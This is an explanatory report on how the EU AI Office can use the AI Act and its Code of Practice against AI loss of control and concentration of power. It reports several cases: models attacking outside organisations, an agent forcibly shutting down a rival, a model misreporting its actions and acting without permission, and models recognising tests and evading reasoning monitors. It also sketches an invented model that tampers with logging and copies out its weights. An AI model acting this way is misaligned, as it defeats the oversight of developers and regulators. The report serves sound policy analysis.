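# How the EU AI Office can address loss of control over AI and concentration of power

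## What is the EU AI Office, and which two dangers are at issue?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. It works under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information from the companies that make these models, evaluate the models, order changes and impose fines.

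This report examines how far the Office can use those powers against two dangers from advanced AI. One is loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The other is concentration of power, in which AI gives a few companies, people or states power that others can no longer check. The AI Act's recitals mention problems of control, but much of what Europe can do about concentration of power depends on other laws and other officials.

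### The AI Act in outline

Most of the AI Act regulates AI systems, meaning finished products and services, according to the harm their use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that scores exams, screens job applicants or rates people for credit, which face the strictest requirements short of a ban. The third carries transparency requirements. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated and deepfakes have needed a label, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most other AI is left unregulated by the Act.

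A separate part of the law, Chapter V, regulates models. In a chatbot, the app that a person types into is a system, and the trained network that produces the answers is a model. The same model may be part of thousands of products from other firms. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exception has large consequences for models that a company runs only in-house.

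The provider is the company, public authority or person that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. It is still a provider if it gives the model away, as long as it does so in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest amendments, covers providers outside the EU on the same terms as those inside it, so it applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as France's Mistral AI.

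Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate the risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of them do so by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025.

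### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products and services that others build on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and a model that met it in 2025 may no longer meet it in 2027.

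In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission gives examples: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale, and "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models".

Capability is hard to judge from outside, so the law uses the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training uses an enormous number of these steps to adjust the model's internal values until its predictions improve, and the threshold applies to the total. A supercomputer performing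 a billion billion (10^18) operations a second would need 10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 10^7 seconds to reach it, or about 116 days without a pause.

The number measures how much calculation went into making the model. It does not measure what the model can do, how many people use it or how dangerous it is. The presumption is based on this number because more training computation has tended to produce more capable models.

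The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The European Commission's list of criteria includes evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. The Commission must also revise the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

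In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that this definition of systemic risk is too narrow. They say a compute threshold can miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large models that play little part in society. They also object to tying systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models. In finance, where regulators have worked with the concept for decades, the danger comes from connections between institutions that allow one failure to set off others.

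The capability test is defensible for loss of control, since a model probably needs considerable skill before it could evade the people running it. The criticism is valid for concentration of power, because a company or government can gain power over others with a moderately capable model if enough people depend on it, and the definition doesn't mention who owns or controls a model.

### Where the Office sits and who decides

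The AI Office is part of the European Commission and has no separate legal existence. Article 3(47) of the AI Act describes it as a "function" of the Commission, and every reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*) gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. In practice, the Office's staff read the documents, test the models and prepare the case, while the Commission makes formal decisions, such as imposing a fine.

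Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees an advantage in central enforcement because it avoids the problems of the EU's data protection law, which is enforced by 27 national authorities, some of them short of resources and inconsistent. But central enforcement is also exposed to political pressure, because the institution that would fine an American developer also negotiates the EU's trade agreements.

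The Office is Directorate A of the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* lists Lucilla Sioli as the Office's director and Henna Virkkunen as the commissioner in charge. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page shows six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Two of the units, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", have names that suggest supervision. The other four cover excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. The Office thus both promotes and polices the AI industry. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in mid-2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European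 Commission’s AI Office*.

Several bodies with confusingly similar names work alongside the Office. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises and coordinates. Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* warned readers early on not to confuse the Board with the Office. The Scientific Panel also advises, and it can issue qualified alerts to formally bring a particular model to the Commission's attention. An Advisory Forum includes industry, start-ups, academics and civil society.

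National authorities supervise most AI systems in their own countries. They cannot enforce Chapter V against providers of general-purpose models, but Article 88 lets them ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, made the Office solely responsible for AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also develops the underlying model, and for AI systems within the very large online platforms and search engines. The Office now generally supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a national authority generally supervises a retailer's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. Some sensitive systems stay with national authorities even if they meet these conditions, including AI for critical infrastructure and for the administration of justice. If a national authority suspects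 a breach in a system the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has four months to tell it whether it will.

### The timetable, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act applies in stages.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
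| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties of model providers; labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban applies: AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed uses such as recruitment, credit, policing and migration (originally August 2026) |
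| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (originally August 2027) |

The year between duties and enforcement was deliberate. Under the original text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, Chapter V applied from August 2025, but Article 101, which contains the fines, did not. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2027 to comply, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* notes. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after the year ended, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

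The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules and little else. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national authorities meant to check the companies. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

The Omnibus did not change the duties of model providers, the definition of systemic risk, the 10^25 threshold or the August 2026 start of enforcement. The rules most directly relevant to loss of control were therefore not delayed, but those for AI in policing, migration and the courts, which are more relevant to state power, will not apply before December 2027.

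### Loss of control

The Code of Practice defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that people cannot direct pursues something other than what they asked for. One that they cannot modify keeps its behaviour despite attempts to retrain it, perhaps by appearing to comply. One that they cannot shut down keeps running, for example because copies of it have reached computers its developer does not control. Control that usually works but fails in an emergency would not count as reliable.

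Limited failures of this sort have already occurred. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report that draws on Bloomberg, describes two from 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude gained access to the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission has asked both companies for information and, according to Bloomberg's sources, plans formal investigations. Both companies briefly failed to direct what their models did, but nothing in the report suggests that either lost the ability to switch its model off.

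### Three forms of concentrated power

Concentration of power has no counterpart to that definition in Article 3, and people use the phrase for situations that have little in common.

One form of concentration of power is the market power of a few firms. Few companies have the chips, data centres and money to train a frontier model. If those companies also own the cloud services, app stores or search engines that others rely on to find customers, they can set prices, favour their own products and decide who gets access. They can do this without breaking the law or wanting political office.

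A small group, such as a government, an army faction or the leadership of an AI company, might also use AI to seize political power or make itself impossible to remove. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and the possibility that these people will refuse has been one of the oldest checks on tyranny. AI systems that do such work on command would weaken that check. Market shares are a poor measure of this danger, because a single capable model could be enough for such a group even if ten developers compete.

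States can also become dependent on foreign suppliers. If a country's ministries, hospitals and armed forces run on another country's models, the supplier could raise prices or change its terms of service and, at worst, a foreign government could order the supplier to cut the country off. DG CONNECT names "European independence in strategic digital technologies" as an aim in the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. Europe could have healthy democracies and a competitive market served by five American firms, and still be dependent on foreign suppliers.

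### Why the remedies can pull apart

Loss of control is the danger that an AI system won't obey people, while concentration of power can occur even when it does, because that danger depends largely on whom the system obeys. A model that follows its owner's every instruction poses little risk of loss of control, but it would be very useful to an owner attempting a coup.

The two concerns also lead to different practical measures. Someone worried mainly about loss of control will want extensive testing before release, tight security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and perhaps fewer developers of the most advanced models. Large firms can afford this testing and security more easily than small ones. Someone worried mainly about market power will want more developers and may favour open release, in which anyone can download the weights, but no authority can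 recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A push for European independence adds another competitor to a race that safety researchers would like to slow.

Reducing one form of concentrated power can also increase another. A subsidised European champion would reduce dependence on American suppliers but might come to dominate its home market. A state that takes close control of AI companies limits their power but increases its own.

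Outside evaluation of models, reporting of serious incidents and knowledge of what companies do with unreleased models would help with both dangers. They would make it harder for an AI system to escape human control unnoticed, or for a small group to secretly use one for its own ends. These measures are close to the AI Office's core powers. Breaking up market power is further from them, although some of the officials who work on it are in the same department as the Office, DG CONNECT, which also enforces the EU's rules for online platforms and digital markets.

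## What must developers do about loss of control?

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk four duties. It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

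The article doesn't mention loss of control by name, but recital 110 of the Act lists systemic risks that include unintended problems of control over models that are out of line with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act that create no duties of their own but guide the interpretation of its articles. A provider that tested only for bioweapons and hacking would therefore struggle to argue that it had assessed its model's systemic risks.

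Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or when a developer has to stop. The Code of Practice fills in much of this, but it largely leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Who wrote the Code, and who signed it

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about two months later than planned. Thirteen independent experts drafted it (World Internet Conference, 2025), and the AI Office organised the process. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers of the models the Code covers (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

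Nine of the experts wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the only one of its three chapters that deals with loss of control. The working groups behind it had three chairs: Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chapter sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk.

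The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so a signatory that follows it can cite this when the Office asks how it meets Article 55. However, Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that providers can rely on the Code only until European technical standards come into effect.

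The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. This makes little difference for loss of control, but xAI has to find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 55 still applies to all of them if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign must show that it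 complies in other ways. Meta therefore has to explain more about how it complies than Google does, but it can still argue that a particular measure in the Code, such as testing by outsiders, is not legally necessary.

### Finding the ways control could fail

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The Framework defines the points during development at which the company will run extra, lighter tests, for instance after a given amount of training computation. It also describes what would make a risk unacceptable, which safeguards each risk level requires, and when the company expects its models to reach the next level. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy, and this forecast could be its earliest warning that a developer expects to have a model able to automate its own research.

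For each model, the signatory then identifies the risks, partly through an open search for possible harms to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, with concentration of power among the examples to consider. Samwald and colleagues also name four risks that a signatory must examine for every model, whatever the search finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory therefore can't skip loss of control because it considers the risk too speculative.

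The chapter distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). Of the 14 listed capabilities, the most relevant to loss of control are acting autonomously, planning over long periods, evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, and automating AI research. Reasoning about its own situation is also relevant, because a model that can do this may recognise a test. The relevant propensities are misalignment with what people intend, harmful resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and colluding with other AI models. The signatory also has to consider the model's surroundings, such as the tools it can use and how closely people supervise it.

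Capabilities and propensities require different evidence. A developer can show that a model lacks the skill to copy itself by giving it as much help as possible and watching it fail. It's much harder to show that a model with the skill would never use it, because testers can test only a small sample of the situations the model will encounter.

The signatory next writes scenarios for how each risk might occur. For example, an invented model called Heron is used by its developer to write software and will be sold as a coding agent. In one scenario, Heron is working on the company's security tools when it weakens the program that records its actions. It then copies its weights to a rented server and keeps running there after the company shuts down the original. The company can test whether Heron can find a flaw in that program, whether it would hide the change, and whether it could get a file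 as large as its weights past the network controls.

### Testing the model

Evaluations must be at least state of the art and must include open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. Evaluators must work hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a poor prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look harmless. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they get access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations.

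Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against them for their findings, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

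The signatory uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate", so two companies could describe the same danger in ways that the AI Office can't compare.

### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

For loss of control, a signatory must define risk tiers, which are levels of how dangerous a model has become. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. Heron's developer might define three tiers. At the lowest, Heron could copy itself to another computer if a person supplied the password. At the next, it could obtain the password itself. At the highest, it could also keep the copy running for a month while security staff searched for it.

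The company explains which safeguards would make the risk acceptable at each tier. It then adds a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, its safeguards may fail, and the model may improve after testing.

A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. On paper this is a strong commitment, since it applies to development as well as sale.

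### Safeguards and security

Samwald and colleagues let the company choose its safeguards and offer examples such as filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. Several of these mainly help against people who misuse a model. Vetting users, for instance, does little if the danger comes from the model itself. The examples most relevant to loss of control come last, under "other emerging safety mitigations". They include methods for seeing into a model's reasoning and defences against a model that undermines its other safeguards. The drafters could not require a proven technique for keeping a highly capable model under control because none existed.

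The security commitments are more concrete. Signatories must treat AI models as possible insider threats, alongside spies and disgruntled employees. They must run models in sandboxes, closed computing environments that make it harder for a model to copy its weights elsewhere, and check training data for tampering. They must also plan for outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A hostile state could spend far more, but each signatory decides for itself whether to expect an attack by one.

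A model is exempt from the security commitments if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download a better model for free. It makes less sense for a model that might copy itself, because the exemption also removes the sandboxing requirement.

### The Model Report

The signatory presents its evidence in the Model Report. The main part is a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable, including the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The signatory also describes how it uses the model to develop, supervise or test other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. The report should also say if the model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read, because that weakens one of the few ways of checking what a model is doing.

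The AI Office receives all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that it can compare the company's summary with what the model did. With only five samples, a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs has about a 0.5% chance of appearing. The Office can ask for more samples, and the company must add any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk.

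Only national security law can justify redactions in the Office's copy. The public gets a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### One model through the calendar

Suppose Heron's developer, a signatory, learns on 4 January 2027 that the training run will pass 10^25 operations, making Heron the company's first model above the threshold. Article 52 of the Act gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission, and it does so on 18 January. It plans to release Heron on 1 June.

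The company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which is 15 February, and at least two weeks before release, which is 18 May. The earlier date applies, so it has until 15 February. It then has five business days, until 22 February, to give the AI Office access to the Framework. If it had notified the Commission only a month before release, the deadline two weeks before release would have come first.

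The company must finish the full risk assessment before it releases Heron on 1 June, and the Model Report is due by the same day. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days late, by 22 June. In that case the company must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for releasing Heron and any developments that change the wider risk, such as a training method that would help others build similar models. Customers could then be using Heron for up to three weeks before the Office sees the full test results.

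A developer can submit its report on the day it releases a model and still be on time. The Code requires no waiting period or approval before release, so the Office may start reading the argument for a model's safety only after the model is on sale.

If Heron is still among the company's most capable models on the market, the company must update its report by 1 December 2027 and at least every six months after that. It can skip an update if Heron hasn't changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if Heron counts as similarly safe. It must update the report sooner if anything seriously weakens the original argument. If the cause is a change the company makes to Heron, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the changed version. It must also review its Framework by 1 June 2028.

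Serious incidents have separate deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If Heron's developer finds out on 10 September 2027, the initial report is due as follows:

| Type of harm | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 12 September |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days | 15 September |
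| Death of a person | 10 days | 20 September |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 25 September |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

If Heron escaped to a rented server, the five-day deadline would apply. If the sandbox stopped the attempt, the event would be a near miss. A near miss may oblige the company to reassess its Framework or update its Model Report, but it doesn't trigger any of the deadlines in the table. This is a weakness in how the rules handle loss of control, because a blocked attempt could well be the first evidence that a model is trying to escape.

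### Companies set their own limits

A signatory defines its own risk tiers, chooses the tests and judges whether the results are acceptable, because the chapter sets no pass mark. It has to justify all of this to the AI Office, but it also proposes the standard by which the Office will judge it.

Samwald and colleagues explain this flexibility in the chapter's recitals. Working out how to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge", so a rule that named one test would soon be out of date. They also want scrutiny to match the risk, and they want to let companies reach the same level of safety more efficiently if they can. The flexible wording can also make the standard stricter. The glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a company can't defend a weak test by saying that its competitors use it too.

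These are good reasons for flexible methods, but weaker reasons for flexible limits. The drafters could have let companies choose how to measure a model's ability to escape and still set a level of that ability at which nobody may release the model. But they may have had little choice in 2025, when there was no agreed way to measure it.

Anthropic's public risk reports show how company-set limits work in practice. They are separate from the Model Reports that go to the AI Office but address much the same question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research, so the company changed one of its own limits after the previous report in February.

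METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had already found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The AI Office will find it hard to prove that a signatory has ignored a threshold if a company and an outside reviewer with access to its private data can disagree on whether a model has crossed it.

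### The exemption for similar models

The "similarly safe or safer" rule lets a signatory skip outside evaluation when a new model resembles an earlier one, called the reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment and had its report delivered to the Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

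The new model must meet three conditions relative to the model it is compared with. It must have no materially different way of causing harm. Its scores on lightweight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, must be no higher, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And the company must know of no other difference between the two models that would materially raise the risk.

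A company's strongest model will rarely qualify for the exemption, because it will score higher than the company's earlier models. The exemption is mainly useful for smaller and cheaper versions of a model. That is sensible for most risks, because a small model is unlikely to contain more information about making viruses than the large one it came from. But loss of control also depends on a model's propensities, and a model can become more deceptive without scoring higher on a benchmark. The company must account for any such differences it knows about, though it is less likely to find them without outside testing.

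### What benchmarks miss

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well public benchmarks cover the risks in the Code, using 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Five were chosen from the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, was added to see whether a newer benchmark would cover them better.

The study then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to label each question with the capabilities and propensities from the Code that the question tested. Experts annotated a sample of 597 questions by hand to check the labels. The model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which is good for a task that requires this much judgement.

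Prandi and colleagues linked 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, to loss of control. Of these, 813 were about misalignment, and most of those came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories, which a model can know without being inclined to act on them. The other 31 tested power-seeking (15), self-reasoning (11) and autonomy (5). No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research.

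The choice of benchmarks explains part of this result. All six consist of written questions with set answers, which can't show whether a model would break out of a sandbox. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also use specialised and often confidential evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo Research. So the study shows that developers' most widely published scores contained almost no information about loss of control, not that developers had failed to test for it. Lightweight benchmarks are therefore a poor basis for exempting a model from outside evaluation, at least for loss of control.

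In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, which took part even though it had refused to sign the Code.

Developers now have tests for automated AI research too, but these are becoming too easy for the models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

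One alternative is to look at what AI is doing inside the company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used non-public information to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The AI Office should have better access to such evidence than METR's readers, since signatories can't remove trade secrets from the Model Reports they send to the Office.

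### How far to trust a company's own assessment

In its August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", partly because of behaviour in tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. In one experiment, where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Claude Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival agent, as ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reported.

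Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

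The review was fairly lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The main finding still raises a problem for the Code. A signatory can reasonably judge a model's risk acceptable because the model isn't capable enough to do great harm, but that argument weakens as models become more capable. The signatory then has to rely on its safeguards and its knowledge of how the model tends to behave, which METR found to be the least convincing parts of Anthropic's case.

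A company's own assessment can stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes the model as more deceptive than its predecessor and says it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Yet it was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

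The Code requires this of signatories, including OpenAI, when they find a model's risks unacceptable. But CNA and Digital Trends attribute the decision to OpenAI's own standards, and neither credits European rules. Those standards apply only to OpenAI, so another signatory with weaker standards could get the same test results and release its model, unless the AI Office rejected its reasoning.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In the safety tests published in its system card, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic has warned that its own models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and may behave differently when they do, according to Kumari's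 *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Samwald and colleagues define deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming on it. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of this, but those techniques are still imperfect. When a new model does better than the last one on a test for deception, it may have become more honest or better at spotting the test. The company that writes the Model Report may not know which, and the AI Office can't find out from the report alone.

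## What can the AI Office compel a company to do?

If the AI Office still has doubts about a model after reading its Model Report, it can demand more information and test the model itself. The Commission can then order changes or impose a fine. These powers escalate, but the Commission doesn't have to go through them in order. For example, it can fine a company for a misleading answer without testing its model.

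The Office's "first tool of choice" is informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where these dialogues aren't enough. Under the AI Act, the Office may also open a more official "structured dialogue" before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures, but a company can't insist on one.

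### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission may demand the documentation a provider must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

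The Office could ask for the full record of every test in which Heron, the invented coding model, tried to get out of its sandbox, even if the Model Report contained only five samples. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing a request, misleading the Office or blocking an evaluation. The Commission may well find it easier to prove that an answer was false than that a risk assessment was poor, because the Code of Practice lets companies set so much of their own standard.

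Christoph notes that in its guidelines, the Commission promises greater trust to providers that have signed the Code and tells the others to expect more of these requests and to give more detail.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The Office almost certainly sent its first requests under this power on 24 August 2026, the date given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. But on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

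Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, on safety and security, the Commission asked companies how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

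The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The Office asked them for the summary and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. A company that has not published a summary therefore risks a formal demand if it also stays out of the informal talks.

By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Its requests to these companies didn't mean it had found a breach. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on other organisations.

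The August letters carried the title "Simple request for information", Mätzler writes. For the AI systems that the Office supervises, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal text of the Digital Omnibus, makes answering a simple request voluntary, but a company that answers must not give incorrect or misleading information. A request by decision is compulsory. The Office must tell the recipient of its right to challenge the decision in court, and a company that refuses to answer can face a penalty for each day of delay.

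Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. It requires the provider to supply whatever the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A developer that ignored a letter from the Office because it called the request "simple" would be taking a serious risk. The developer could argue in court that the Office had presented the request as voluntary, but the wording of both articles counts against that argument.

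### Testing the model

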